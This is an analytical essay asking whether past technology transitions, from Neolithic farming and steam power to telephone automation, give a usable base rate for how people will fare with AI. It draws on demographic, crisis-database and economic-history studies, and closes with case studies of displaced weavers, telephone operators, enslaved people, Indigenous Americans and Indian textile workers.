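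The team had no censuses, so they used radiocarbon dates. A larger population leaves more sites with charcoal, seeds and bones for archaeologists to date, so the number of dated sites is a rough guide to how many people lived in a region. Because a radiocarbon measurement gives a range of possible calendar years, the researchers spread each date over its range. They then added up the results to get a curve that should rise and fall with the region's population. They merged dates from the same site that were close together in time so that heavily excavated villages wouldn't dominate the curve.

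Such a curve will have some bumps by chance, so the team simulated 50,000 curves for each region, assuming that population had grown at a steady rate. They then looked for rises and falls in the real curve that were too large to fit this assumption.

The study covered 7,944 dates from 12 regions, ranging from Ireland and Scotland to southern Germany and the Rhône valley. In ten regions, population rose significantly when farming arrived and later dropped back to the long-term trend or, in Scotland and Ireland, below it. The exceptions were central and northern Germany. Most regions showed signs that population had at some point fallen by about 30 to 60 percent, which is what historians estimate for the Black Death.

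Similar patterns appear elsewhere. Porčić, Blagojević and Stefanović (2016), in *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans*, found that the region's population grew rapidly after farming arrived in about 6200 BC, with a bust in about 5400 BC. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* describes a population peak in the central Mediterranean about 7,500 years ago, then a decline of roughly a thousand years. Farming in Europe survived these busts, and Kondor, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe*, note that later booms and busts took place on a rising population trend.

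Dated sites are an indirect measure of population, so the size of these falls is uncertain. Some farmers may have moved away, for instance from the Paris Basin to Britain. Migration can't easily explain the falls in Ireland, Scotland and southern England, where population rose and fell at roughly the same times. Cemeteries provide a partial check, because a growing population buries a larger share of young people. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* confirms the boom from cemetery data, but the later dip is not statistically significant.

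Pollen is a better check on whether people abandoned their land. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* (2026) reports that forest grew back there between 2900 and 2500 BC, as it would if people had left their fields and pastures. But farming had reached the area more than 2,000 years earlier, and a society that farms for that long before declining has surely adapted to farming.

The cause of the early busts is also unknown. Shennan's team compared the population curves with seven climate records and found no convincing connection. They suggested that farmers may have exhausted the soil, outgrown their food supply, relied on too few crops and animals, or suffered epidemics, but called these ideas speculative. Other archaeologists link some of the declines to climate.

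The collapse was a consequence of how people farmed if they wore out their soil, but it may have been bad luck if the weather changed. In either case, and leaving aside farming's effects on health, listing farming as one success leaves out a serious reversal in most of the regions that Shennan's team studied.

### What happens to societies in crisis

Historians of collapse have tended to write about a few famous disasters, such as the fall of the Roman Empire. Such a sample is as biased as a list of famous inventions, but in the opposite direction. Researchers at Seshat, a databank on past societies, have tried to avoid this bias by building a database that also includes crises that ended mildly. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) describes the database, which covers 168 crises from prehistory to the industrial era.

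A society qualifies for the database, whether or not it collapsed, if unrest, failing institutions or political instability seem to have increased compared with about 50 years earlier. *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (FJehn, 2024) summarises an early version of the study and reports that the team found 250 candidates and dropped those with too little information.

They then recorded which of 15 bad outcomes, such as civil war, an epidemic or the assassination of a ruler, occurred in each crisis, and measured its severity by the total. *Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from both ends of the scale. During the French Wars of Religion in the late sixteenth century, more than three million people died from violence, hunger or disease, and the ruling Valois dynasty ended. The cities of ancient Phoenicia suffered little damage when the Bronze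 Age world around them collapsed.

Hoyer and colleagues found no typical crisis. The outcomes were uncorrelated, so knowing that a society had an epidemic, for example, would not help much to predict whether it also had a civil war. In FJehn's summary, about half of the crises involved a civil war and only about 5 percent ended in some kind of collapse, which would be roughly eight of 168 cases.

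Yet in a policy brief about the same research, Hoyer, Francois and colleagues (2026) write that the "vast majority" of crises led to massive loss of life, the failure of critical institutions, civil war or complete collapse. The two descriptions are compatible because the brief counts several outcomes as severe. But the failure rate taken from this single database could be 5 percent, 50 percent or much higher, depending on how bad an outcome must be to count as failure.

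Gaps in the evidence affect the severity scores too. In Seshat's entry on Tiwanaku, an Andean state that collapsed between about AD 1000 and 1150, the researchers recorded a collapse and inferred a fall in population. They marked civil war, uprisings, the assassination of rulers and several other outcomes as unknown. A simple count of known disasters will make a crisis like this look milder than one in a society that kept written chronicles.

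*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) uses a method from medical research on the risk of death to study how a state's risk of ending changes with age. The researchers' database covers 324 states between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and they compared it with data on 291 states from Seshat, according to Resilience, a website about sustainability. The risk rose steeply over about the first 200 years of a state's existence and then levelled off. Possible reasons for the rise include environmental damage, growing inequality and institutions that enrich a few people at others' expense.

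The end of a state is a poor measure of how its people fared. Luke Kemp, one of Scheffer's co-authors, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that ordinary people were often better off after an early state fell, because its rulers had lived by exploiting them. A survival study also measures the risk that a state will end in a given period, not the share of states that failed to adapt to something. Nearly every ancient state ended eventually, so counting each ending as a failure to adapt would give a failure rate close to 100 percent over a long enough period.

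### Were these collapses about technology?

One objection to adding these datasets is that most of the collapses may have had nothing to do with a new technology. The class would then be "all societies under stress", and we could learn little about technological change from its failure rate.

The objection is largely correct. Scheffer and colleagues list conquest, coups, earthquakes and droughts as immediate causes of a state's end. *Crises Averted* attributes the build-up to a crisis to falling living standards, too many ambitious people competing for too few elite positions, and governments running short of money. The causes suggested in the first nine entries of Seshat's list of crises include drought, a volcanic winter, overpopulation and quarrels over a throne, but not a newly adopted technology. Seven of the nine entries come from the Americas, so they aren't a representative sample,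 but they give little reason to think that the rest of the database contains many failed technology transitions.

But a technology can matter without being the immediate cause. The archaeologist Tim Kohler, another of Scheffer's co-authors, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other catastrophes "are just triggers", whose effect depends on what is happening inside a society. A drought that foragers could escape by moving might ruin a village that depends on its fields. Farming would have exposed the villagers to the drought, even if a historian blamed the drought for their ruin.

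Counting only the collapses that a technology demonstrably caused would make the failure rate too low, because nobody applies the same test to the successes. Britain grew rich after adopting steam power, and most lists count it as a successful adaptation without separating the wealth that came from steam from the wealth that came from trade, empire or good harvests.

### A rule for including a collapse

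It is fairer to choose cases by what a society adopted, before considering how things turned out. A rule of this kind could have two conditions. A society belongs in the class if:

1. it took up a new general-purpose technology, and most of its people came to depend on that technology for their living; and
2. evidence covers a set period after adoption well enough to reveal a collapse if there was one.

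Whoever applies the rule should set the period before looking at the outcomes. It might be 1,000 years for prehistoric farming, where radiocarbon dates are too imprecise for a much shorter period, and 100 years for an industrial technology. Every outcome within the period then counts, good or bad. They can also note whether the technology probably contributed to each collapse, so that readers can calculate the failure rate with and without the doubtful cases.

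Early farming in the central Balkans belongs in the class. Farming was new to the region in about 6200 BC, people there came to depend on it, and the radiocarbon dates cover the next thousand years. The bust came after about 800 years, so we count the case as a collapse and note that the cause is unknown. If we had tracked outcomes for only 500 years, the case would still be in the class but would count as a success.

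The fall of China's Western Han dynasty doesn't belong in the class. Seshat records that Wang Mang, a regent, had the emperor poisoned in the first years AD, put a one-year-old relative on the throne and defeated several uprisings. This crisis was a struggle for power in a society that wasn't reorganising itself around a new technology. Tasmania doesn't belong either, because its people lost tools and did not adopt a new one.

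The rule also admits societies that came through well. In England after 1819, people who had moved to the new industrial cities protested and rioted over low pay, bad housing and their lack of a vote. Hoyer and colleagues count this among four crises that governments defused through reform, in this case partly through labour laws. England had recently taken up steam power and the factory, so it belongs in the class for the same reason as the Balkan farmers. (The people who lost their livelihoods in such a society are a separate matter.)

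Valois France is harder to place. Printing had reached the country about a century before the Wars of Religion, and Protestant reformers used it to spread their ideas. But most French people still lived by farming, so the case fails the first condition. That condition also excludes printing everywhere else. Anyone who relaxes it to count printing as a past success would have to include the French wars too.

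This rule would leave out most of the 168 crises and 324 states. Those datasets are still useful for learning how severe crises become and what makes societies fragile. They can't supply the failure rate, because Hoyer and colleagues chose societies already in trouble and Scheffer and colleagues chose states regardless of what technology they were adopting.

### If only modern states count

An optimist could accept all this and reply that ancient collapses are irrelevant. The first farmers of the Balkans knew nothing about germs or soil chemistry, and they had no government that could bring in grain from another region. Modern states have scientists to find out what is going wrong and officials to do something about it, so perhaps we should consider only transitions since the industrial revolution.

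This reply has some merit, since modern medicine or fertiliser might have prevented the early farming busts if disease or exhausted soil caused them. But the crisis data do not show the steady improvement we would expect if the reply were right. In the 2024 preprint of their study, Hoyer and colleagues report that neither the size of a state's administration nor how recently the state existed did much to predict a crisis's outcomes. Crises were about as severe in 1850 as in 1000 BC, according to FJehn, and states with more complex administrations tended to reform less.

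These findings are limited evidence about the present. The database stops in the early twentieth century, before antibiotics and most welfare states, and the size of a bureaucracy is a poor measure of scientific knowledge. Seshat's *Exploring Polycrises* describes plans to add modern and contemporary crises, which would be a better test. Scheffer, quoted by the University of Exeter, expects that modern societies will not be "immune to the mechanisms" that destabilised earlier ones, but his data end in 1800.

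Restricting the class to modern states would also exclude all 324 states in Scheffer's database, every early farming region, and ten of the 24 technologies in Lipsey and colleagues' catalogue, from the domestication of plants to printing. An optimist who excluded the collapses of early farming societies would have to stop counting farming as a success too. Of the familiar list of farming, steam, electricity and computers, only steam and electricity would then remain as completed transitions, because the computer transition isn't over.

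Two successes out of two are very weak evidence. If the true failure rate per transition were p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent transitions would be (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance stays above 5 percent until p reaches about 78 percent for two transitions, or about 53 percent for four.

The optimist could instead keep the older cases and adjust the estimate for what has changed since. This preserves the sample, but the size of the adjustment needs its own evidence, and the crisis data so far don't support a large one.

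## Should a nation, a class or the species be the unit?

A country can gain overall from a technology transition while some of its people lose heavily, as Britain's handloom weavers did. Whether the transition counts as a success therefore depends on the unit of analysis.

### One country, three verdicts

In a hypothetical country of 100 people, each person earns 100 coins a year, for a total of 10,000. A new machine halves the incomes of ten people and raises everyone else's by a fifth. Total income rises to (90 × 120) + (10 × 50) = 11,300 coins.

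| What we judge by | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | Up 13 percent | Success |
| Share of people who gain | 90 percent | Success for most |
| Income of the worst-off group | Down 50 percent | Failure |

All three results are correct. If five transitions went like this, a historian would find five successes when counting countries and five failures when counting only the groups that lost their livelihoods.

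The winners gained 1,800 coins between them and the losers lost 500. A tax of 500 coins could restore the losers' incomes and still leave the winners 1,300 coins better off. But the ninety winners would have to agree to pay it, and total income is 11,300 coins whether they do or not, so the total doesn't show whether the country compensated its losers.

Total income also gives more weight to people who earned more to begin with. Suppose the ten were skilled craftsmen who earned 300 coins each. The same percentage changes would then raise the total by only 2.5 percent, and the total would have fallen if the craftsmen had earned more than 360 coins each. Craftsmen who started at 300 coins would drop to 150, still more than the 120 that everyone else now earns. They would have lost the most without being the poorest, so a test based on the worst-off group has to define "worst-off" as either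 the largest loss or the lowest income.

### Nations

Nations are a convenient unit because governments and statistical offices keep national records. *The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) contains such records for 104 technologies in 161 countries since 1800. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries and reports that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

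Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied 25 technologies in 139 countries, from cotton spindles to the internet. They wanted to separate the date at which a technology reached a country from how heavily people there came to use it. For each country, they traced the use of a technology over time, such as the number of telephone lines relative to the size of the economy. These curves have much the same shape everywhere, rising steeply at first and then flattening. A late start shifts the curve to the right, and light use shifts it down. Without the adjustments for income, the curve is

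y = a + bt + c ln(t − τ − D),

where y is the logarithm of the amount in use, t is the year, τ is the year of invention, and D is the adoption lag in years. The height of the curve, a, depends on how heavily the country uses the technology. Because the last term makes the curve flatten with time, a curve that is still bending sharply belongs to a country that started recently. This lets the researchers estimate a starting date that nobody recorded. It fails when the records begin after the curve has straightened, and only 65 percent of their estimates were plausible and precise enough to use.

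The average adoption lag was 42 years, ranging from 130 years for spindles to six for the internet. Lags shrank faster in non-Western countries than in Western ones (a group that includes Japan), but the gap in how intensively countries used the technologies widened. The average country used them 47 percent as intensively as the Western group, and the shortfall was larger for newer inventions. Average Western income was 1.9 times non-Western income in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in how technologies spread can account for about three-quarters of that increase. Late adoption mattered most in the nineteenth century, while less intensive use mattered most in the twentieth.

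In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, the economists Fink, Menéndez and Raffo of the World Intellectual Property Organization extended the data to 31 technologies. They found an average lag of 41 years, and that use in developing economies was 53 percent of the level in advanced ones. Recent mobile networks reversed this pattern, with developing economies at 135 percent of the advanced level for 4G. But the mobile network figures count people living within range of a signal, which is a weak guide to what they do with it. For the internet, where the data count users, the average country was at about 44 percent.

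A forecaster could draw opposite conclusions from these studies, depending on what counts as adapting. Nearly every country succeeded eventually if adapting means that the technology arrives, but most fell short if it means using the technology as fully as the leading countries do. Neither conclusion settles how people fared, because a country can fall short of the leaders and still be much better off than before.

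The political scientist Jeffrey Ding also thinks that using a technology widely matters more than getting it early. He argues that a country gains economic power by spreading a general-purpose technology through most of its economy, even if another country invented it. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss his cases in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. German scientists led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead because its manufacturers adopted machine tools across many industries. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American businesses took up computers more widely. Ding credits this spread to institutions that train large numbers of ordinary engineers, such as the mechanics' institutes that held night lectures in industrial Britain.

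Ding's theory explains which great power overtakes another, which limits its use for a base rate. He says every country in his historical cases ranked among the six most powerful of its time. Success in a race for power is also relative. In Ding's account, Germany and Japan both lost to the United States, but both became rich, and few people would say they failed to adapt. In a review of Ding's book, Daniel Drezner objects that it is "devoid of politics", since even a burst of productivity creates winners and losers within a country. Another reviewer, the historian Victor Seow, asks who decides what counts as successful uptake.

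### Missing states and colonies

National statistics also tend to leave out nations that no longer exist. When a country broke up or merged with others, Comin and Hobijn treated the whole and its largest part as one country if that part held most of the territory, as with the Soviet Union and Russia. They list Czechoslovakia separately from its successors because it split into more or less equal parts. A small state absorbed by a large neighbour therefore has no separate record after the merger, and the data can't show what happened to its people.

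Many states disappeared during the industrial era. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that nearly half the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist. The number depends heavily on what counts as a state. According to *Before Colonization*, an Asian Review of Books review of a 2025 book by Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths, a standard list has only 23 states for 1820, all in Europe and the Americas, while Butcher and Griffiths count about 219. To qualify for the standard list, a state needed diplomats from both Britain and France.

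*States and their international relations since 1816* (Butcher and Griffiths, 2020) describes a dataset that identifies 482 sovereign states between 1816 and 2016. Fewer than 200 exist today. Butcher (2025) points out in *Before Colonization* that researchers measure development by state, and that leaving out hundreds of states casts doubt on whether theories about centralised government hold outside Europe. The same doubt applies to a base rate built only from the countries that remain.

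Technology did not cause all these endings, but colonial conquest was a major cause, and industrial powers carried out much of it. The rule for including collapses would miss most of the victims, because a kingdom that fell to an industrial power before it had any steam engines never came to depend on steam. The rule is still suitable for asking how adopters fared, but asking how nations fared as steam power spread requires also counting the nations that were conquered.

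Colonies raise a similar problem. In 1925, 97 of today's independent countries were colonies, according to Our World in Data's *A century ago, around half of today's independent countries were European colonies*. This count follows modern borders (Our World in Data, *Number of European overseas colonies*, 2023), so it doesn't show how many separate societies were under colonial rule. A railway in a colony adds to the country's freight tonnage even if foreigners decided where it ran and took the profits, so by that measure a people with no government of its own could appear to be adapting well.

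Nations are still the right unit for some purposes. A national government can tax the winners, retrain workers and regulate a technology, so its record is relevant to how well governments will handle AI. But even complete national data wouldn't show who lost within each country. In Comin and Mestieri's model, all households in a country are identical. That is reasonable for studying average income, but it means the model can't show some households losing while others gain.

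### People, occupations and lineages

A class is a group of people with a similar economic position, such as landowners or wage earners, and an occupation is a particular kind of work. Either can disappear while the descendants of its members prosper.

Suppose a handloom weaver is 40 when power looms halve his earnings. He has spent 25 years learning to weave and knows no other trade, so he keeps weaving and dies poor. No young people take up the work, and within a generation there are no handloom weavers. His daughter works in a mill. Her son becomes a railway clerk and earns more than the weaver ever did.

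The weaver himself never recovered, and his occupation vanished, but his descendants did well. His grandson had no weaving skill to lose, so he could train for whatever work the new economy offered, and he bought cheaper cloth. His success depended on the economy having other work for him, so it would be rash to assume the same outcome for a technology that could also do most of the new jobs.

An occupation can also disappear without anyone losing a job. Suppose people in a trade each work for 40 years, their ages are evenly spread, and employers stop hiring. If the trade takes 40 years to disappear, everyone can stay until retirement. If it takes ten, a quarter will have retired and the rest must find other work. Both cases look the same in a list of extinct occupations.

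An occupation can also survive while the people in it suffer, if employers replace experienced workers with cheaper ones who know the new machines. Whether it survives may depend on how broadly we define it. Handloom weaving died out in Britain, but textile work grew for decades afterwards.

Judging by lineages has some appeal because many parents would accept hardship to give their children a better life, but the weaver didn't choose this exchange, and his grandson's salary did nothing for him. Lineages are also prone to survivorship bias, since a weaver who was too poor to marry, or whose children died, has no grandchildren to include. After a few generations, descendants' incomes mostly reflect how the whole country has done, so a study of lineages may largely repeat the national result and shouldn't be counted as separate evidence that displaced people recover.

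The case for using people or occupations is that this is where the costs of a transition fall. A single census can list hundreds of occupations, so the sample is also much larger than a list of general-purpose technologies. The danger is in how we select them. If we study only the groups that are famous for having been ruined, nearly all of them will have been ruined. A fairer method would take every occupation in a census from before the technology arrived and follow the people in each one, including those who moved into better work. (What happened to particular displaced groups is a separate question.)

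### The species

If the species is the unit, there is only one case, and nobody could have recorded any result except survival. Survival is also a very low standard. If a transition killed 99 percent of the eight billion people alive today, the species would still survive, with 80 million people left. The population busts among Europe's early farmers and the end of hundreds of states in the colonial era did not endanger the species. Human survival therefore provides almost no evidence that people will fare well.

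There is still a good argument for using the species as the unit when the question is whether AI could cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Harm to one group, however terrible, is different in kind because other people remain. Outsiders can take in refugees, and later generations can learn from what went wrong. A nation may also regain control after losing it, as Korea, Cambodia and other former colonies did when they regained their independence. A colonised people could look for allies abroad, but humanity would have nobody to turn to if people had lost control everywhere.

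We also can't work out the chance of a disaster for everyone from how often disasters befall groups. Suppose humanity consists of ten groups, each with a one-in-ten chance of ruin in some transition. If their fates are independent, the chance that all ten are ruined is one in ten billion. If a single cause would ruin either all of them or none, the chance is one in ten. Each group's record could look the same in both cases. A forecaster needs to know whether the groups are exposed to the same danger, which depends on how the technology works and how closely it connects them.

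Even if the species is treated separately, the history of groups can provide evidence about mechanisms, such as whether people keep their political influence after employers stop needing their labour. That evidence can make gradual disempowerment more or less believable, though it can't supply the percentage of species that were disempowered. An opponent might reply that treating the species separately lets pessimists ignore the historical record, but that would be true only if they dismissed this evidence as well.

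### Matching the unit to the claim

The unit for a claim should be the group whose bad outcome would make the claim false, and the base rate should come from past cases of that kind. The table applies this rule to five claims about AI.

| Claim | Unit | Past case that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that adopt AI will become richer | Nation | A country that became poorer after adopting a technology, even if it later disappeared |
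| People who lose their jobs to AI will recover | Person | A worker whose earnings never returned to their old level |
| There will still be work for translators | Occupation | An occupation that disappeared |
| Displaced workers' grandchildren will be better off | Lineage | A family that was still poorer two generations later |
| Humanity will survive and stay in control | Species | None available, so the claim needs evidence about mechanisms |

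A success at one level supports only limited conclusions about another. If a nation's average income rises, at least some of its people have gained, but perhaps not most of them. If one nation survives, so has the species, but the species could survive the ruin of almost every nation. We can also infer little about the danger to the species from the ruin of one nation.

The City AM columnist broke this rule by answering a professor's worry about jobs with a claim about humanity. To answer the professor, the columnist needed to show that workers who lost their jobs in earlier transitions usually found equally good ones. A pessimist would make the opposite mistake by citing the ruined weavers as a precedent for human extinction.

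## What happened to displaced groups?

Displaced groups are people who lost their livelihood, land or power in a transition. Five such groups left enough evidence to trace what happened to them: British handloom weavers, American telephone operators, enslaved people in the American South, Indigenous Americans and Indian textile workers. They are not a representative sample, so the share that did badly should not be used as a base rate. They are more useful for explaining why some displaced people recovered and others did not.

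### Handloom weavers in Britain

Spinning machines made handloom weavers prosperous before power looms ruined them. In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton into yarn. By about 1795 machines had cut this to 300 hours, and manufacturers needed far more people to weave the cheap yarn into cloth. Many former spinners took up weaving because it was easy to learn, cheap to start, and could be done at home. The number of handloom weavers grew from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820 (Allen 2017, *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*). Around 1770 a weaver had earned about 70 percent of a building labourer's wage. Allen estimates that from 1793 to 1817 weavers earned nearly twice what they would have at that ratio.

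*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) puts a weaver's weekly earnings at 240 pence in 1806, 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. Workers in cotton factories earned 121 pence in 1806 and 124 in 1820. A parliamentary committee calculated how many pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver could buy if he spent his whole weekly income on one of them. The average of the four fell from 281 pounds around 1800 to 103 pounds around 1820. Weavers also seem to have worked much longer hours for less money. They had petitioned for some of the parliamentary inquiries and had a reason to exaggerate, but witnesses with no sympathy for them described the same decline.

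David Ricardo, a founder of modern economics, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably persuaded him, though no known document proves it.

Acemoglu and Johnson's argument depends on the difference between what workers produce on average and what one more worker would add. Suppose ten weavers make 100 pieces of cloth a week, and a factory then makes 200 pieces with two people minding the looms. Output per worker has risen from 10 pieces to 100. But if two people can mind every loom, a third would add nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire one. Productivity can therefore rise sharply while the demand for labour falls. Acemoglu and Johnson say workers gain if the new machines also create new tasks for people, or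 if other industries expand enough to hire them. Even then, workers may need bargaining power to get a share. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and the law stopped workers from bargaining together.

The power loom can't explain the whole decline, however. By 1820 weavers' earnings had more than halved, yet only about 11,000 people worked at power looms. Overcrowding probably caused part of this early fall, since about 56,000 more people entered handloom weaving between 1806 and 1820. Allen, however, dates the collapse in wages to the 1820s, when power looms were spreading quickly, and most of the good years he describes come after Acemoglu and Johnson say the golden age ended. The size of the fall also depends on the starting date, because a fall measured from the peak includes the loss of a windfall.

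Some historians think weavers stayed in the trade because they hated factory discipline. The historian E. P. Thompson described families who worked together at home, talked and sang as they wove, and chose when to eat. But they also had few other jobs to take. Cotton factories in Lancashire, where most of the weavers lived, hired too slowly to absorb them until the 1820s, and no other industry was booming.

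Hand weavers' high pay may have hastened their replacement. The first commercially successful power loom, patented in 1802, averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, against 65 for a good weaver working by hand. Allen calculates that it could compete only because weavers were so expensive. If weavers had still earned their old relative wage, a power loom would have needed to run about twice as fast to be profitable. He finds support in Ulster, where wages were low and people still wove linen by hand in the 1840s. Power looms spread there after famine and emigration had made labour scarce.

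Hand spinners in the cotton districts rioted against machines in 1779 but mostly stopped afterwards, because the expanding weaving trade offered them work. They had no more political power than the weavers did forty years later, but their experience differed because mechanised spinning, unlike mechanised weaving, created a large demand for labour at the next stage of production.

### American telephone operators

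In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, which ran most of the network, then began installing mechanical switches that let customers dial for themselves. By 1940 the new switches served more than half the country's telephones.

In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) took advantage of AT&T's switch to dialling one city at a time. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, in 1939. They dated the switches from company archives and thousands of newspaper articles, and concentrated on 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. If employment in the cities that switched had moved in step with employment elsewhere before the switch, the machines probably caused any divergence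 afterward.

To find out what happened to women already working as operators, the researchers followed individuals from one census to the next. Many women changed their names when they married, so the researchers used family trees from a genealogy website to link the records. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators in cities that didn't, and with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods.

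Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Among the women still working, the switch raised the chance of being in a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points. These effects would probably have been larger if fewer women of the time had left paid work anyway. In a government survey of 78 displaced operators, 18 were back with the telephone company after a year and 33 had found work in other industries, often after a spell of unemployment and at lower pay.

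Young women who reached working age later did much better. The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as a city switched, which removed about 2 percent of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women. Yet the share of these women in work hardly changed, and more of them became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers. The youngest, aged 16 to 20, moved mainly into restaurant work, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2 percent.

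Feigenbaum and Gross considered several reasons why employment held up. The most likely is that employers found new uses for workers who had become available. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor who had struggled to compete with the telephone company for staff could now hire a stenographer to take notes. The other explanations had less support. Dialling didn't make telephone service cheaper, since companies often raised their rates when they installed it. It saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year, too little to make the whole economy more productive. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no sign that the young women had pushed other groups out of work. Older operators found it harder to change jobs, because they had spent years on a skill that few other employers needed.

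The estimates for later cohorts are too imprecise to rule out a modest fall in wages, or to rule out with confidence a fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs. After the switch, employment fell in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, and cities that depended on manufacturing also adjusted less well. New work appeared where employers were hiring and were willing to hire women.

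The machines also spread slowly across the country. In a companion paper, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross explain that AT&T took nearly a century to automate call switching because so many of its other activities depended on the operators. Young women therefore had time to train for something else, even though the change within a city was sudden.

### Enslaved people and the cotton gin

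Eli Whitney built his cotton gin in 1793. The cotton that grew best across most of the American South had sticky seeds, and a person could clean only about a pound of it a day by hand, while a gin could clean around fifty. According to figures that Acemoglu and Johnson quote, the American crop rose from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821 and became the main supply for Lancashire's mills.

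The cotton gin sped up cleaning, which raised the demand for people to plant and pick cotton, much as spinning machines had raised the demand for weavers. But enslaved people could not ask for higher wages or leave for a better employer, so their owners took the gains, and the price of an enslaved person rose. Congress banned imports of enslaved people from 1808, so cotton planters bought them from the older slave states. Historians estimate that slaveholders and traders forced about a million people to move to the cotton regions before the Civil War, often separating them from their families.

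American censuses recorded the growth of the enslaved population:

| Year | Enslaved people | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 698,000 | 18 percent |
| 1810 | 1,191,000 | 16 percent |
| 1830 | 2,009,000 | 16 percent |
| 1860 | 3,954,000 | 13 percent |

This nearly sixfold increase is weak evidence of the gin's effect, though writers often cite it. The enslaved population grew about 2.5 percent a year, mostly through births, and the free population grew faster. The change in where enslaved people lived is better evidence. In 1800 the Mississippi Territory had about 3,500 enslaved people. By 1860 there were about 870,000 in Mississippi and Alabama, which Congress had formed largely from that territory. It is hard to imagine planters moving so many people there without a profitable way to clean the cotton.

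Historians disagree about how much else to attribute to technology. Some take the traditional view that slavery was dying out in the South until the gin revived it. Sceptics reply that planters already had profitable crops and that other kinds of gin existed before Whitney's. Scholars also disagree about why the amount of cotton each person picked in a day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862, a gain that went to the owners whatever its cause. The economists Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode attribute most of the increase to new varieties of cotton that were easier to pick. The historian Edward Baptist attributes it to torture, which overseers used to enforce rising quotas.

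Acemoglu and Johnson observe that several economic historians have praised the rapid growth in American cotton supply as a cause of Britain's industrial success without mentioning that slavery intensified. An account of this transition that counts Britain's cotton industry as a success should also include the people who grew its cotton.

### Indigenous Americans after 1492

Europeans who reached the Americas in three-masted sailing ships brought smallpox, measles, influenza and other diseases that were new to the people there. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) estimates that 60.5 million people lived in the Americas in 1492 and about 6 million in 1600, a fall of 90 percent.

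Nobody took a census before the Europeans arrived, and epidemics often spread ahead of the Europeans. Estimates of the original population therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as tribute records, army sizes and the remains of houses. Koch and colleagues collected 119 published estimates for seven regions, without judging their quality, and added them together in every possible combination. The middle half of the results ran from 44.8 to 78.2 million people.

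They had far fewer estimates for the population after the epidemics, so they used a single figure of 6 million for 1600. Their range for the loss, 87 to 92 percent, therefore reflects uncertainty only about the starting population. Their death toll of 54.5 million is the difference between two populations a century apart, so it includes the effect of falling birth rates and is not strictly a count of people who died in epidemics.

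A loss of 90 percent is far worse than that of the Black Death. Koch and colleagues explain the difference by the number of diseases. If eight diseases arrived one after another and each killed 30 percent of those still alive, the share left would be

0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06,

or about 6 percent. This simple calculation leaves out births between epidemics, but it shows how outbreaks that a society might survive singly could destroy it together.

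The main dispute is over why the diseases killed so many. The *virgin soil* hypothesis is that Indigenous Americans were especially vulnerable because their ancestors had never been exposed to these diseases. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* contrasts this view, which is the most widely accepted, with another that gives disease a smaller role and emphasises war, killings, poor sanitation and falling birth rates. The two views overlap, since Koch and colleagues treat epidemics as the main cause but accept that forced labour, forced relocation and hunger made them deadlier. A village in which most adults are ill at harvest time may starve, and starving people are less likely to survive the next disease.

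Some of the worst epidemics may not have arrived on European ships. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) argues that the outbreaks of 1545 and 1576, which killed 7 to 17 million people in the Mexican highlands, were native fevers that rodents spread during extreme drought. But in 2018 Åshild Vågene and colleagues found DNA from a form of salmonella in victims of the 1545 epidemic, and suggested that Europeans might have brought it. The cause is still uncertain. The smallpox epidemic of 1519 to 1520, which killed 5 to 8 million people in Mexico, certainly came from overseas.

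### Spinners and weavers in India

In the early eighteenth century, Indian spinners were reputed to be the most productive in the world. British machines had destroyed that advantage by the 1790s. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that India's share of the world's manufactured goods fell from about a quarter in 1750 to about 2 percent in 1900.

These shares exaggerate the decline, because world output roughly quadrupled over the period. If India had kept producing the same amount, its share would still have fallen to about 6 percent. If the estimates are right, the fall to 2 percent means India's output dropped by about two-thirds. Employment figures are scarcer. Amiya Bagchi compared an early survey of Bihar, in eastern India, with the 1901 census and concluded that the share of people who depended on industry had fallen from about 18 percent to 8.5 percent. Critics have questioned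 whether the two sources counted the same kinds of workers.

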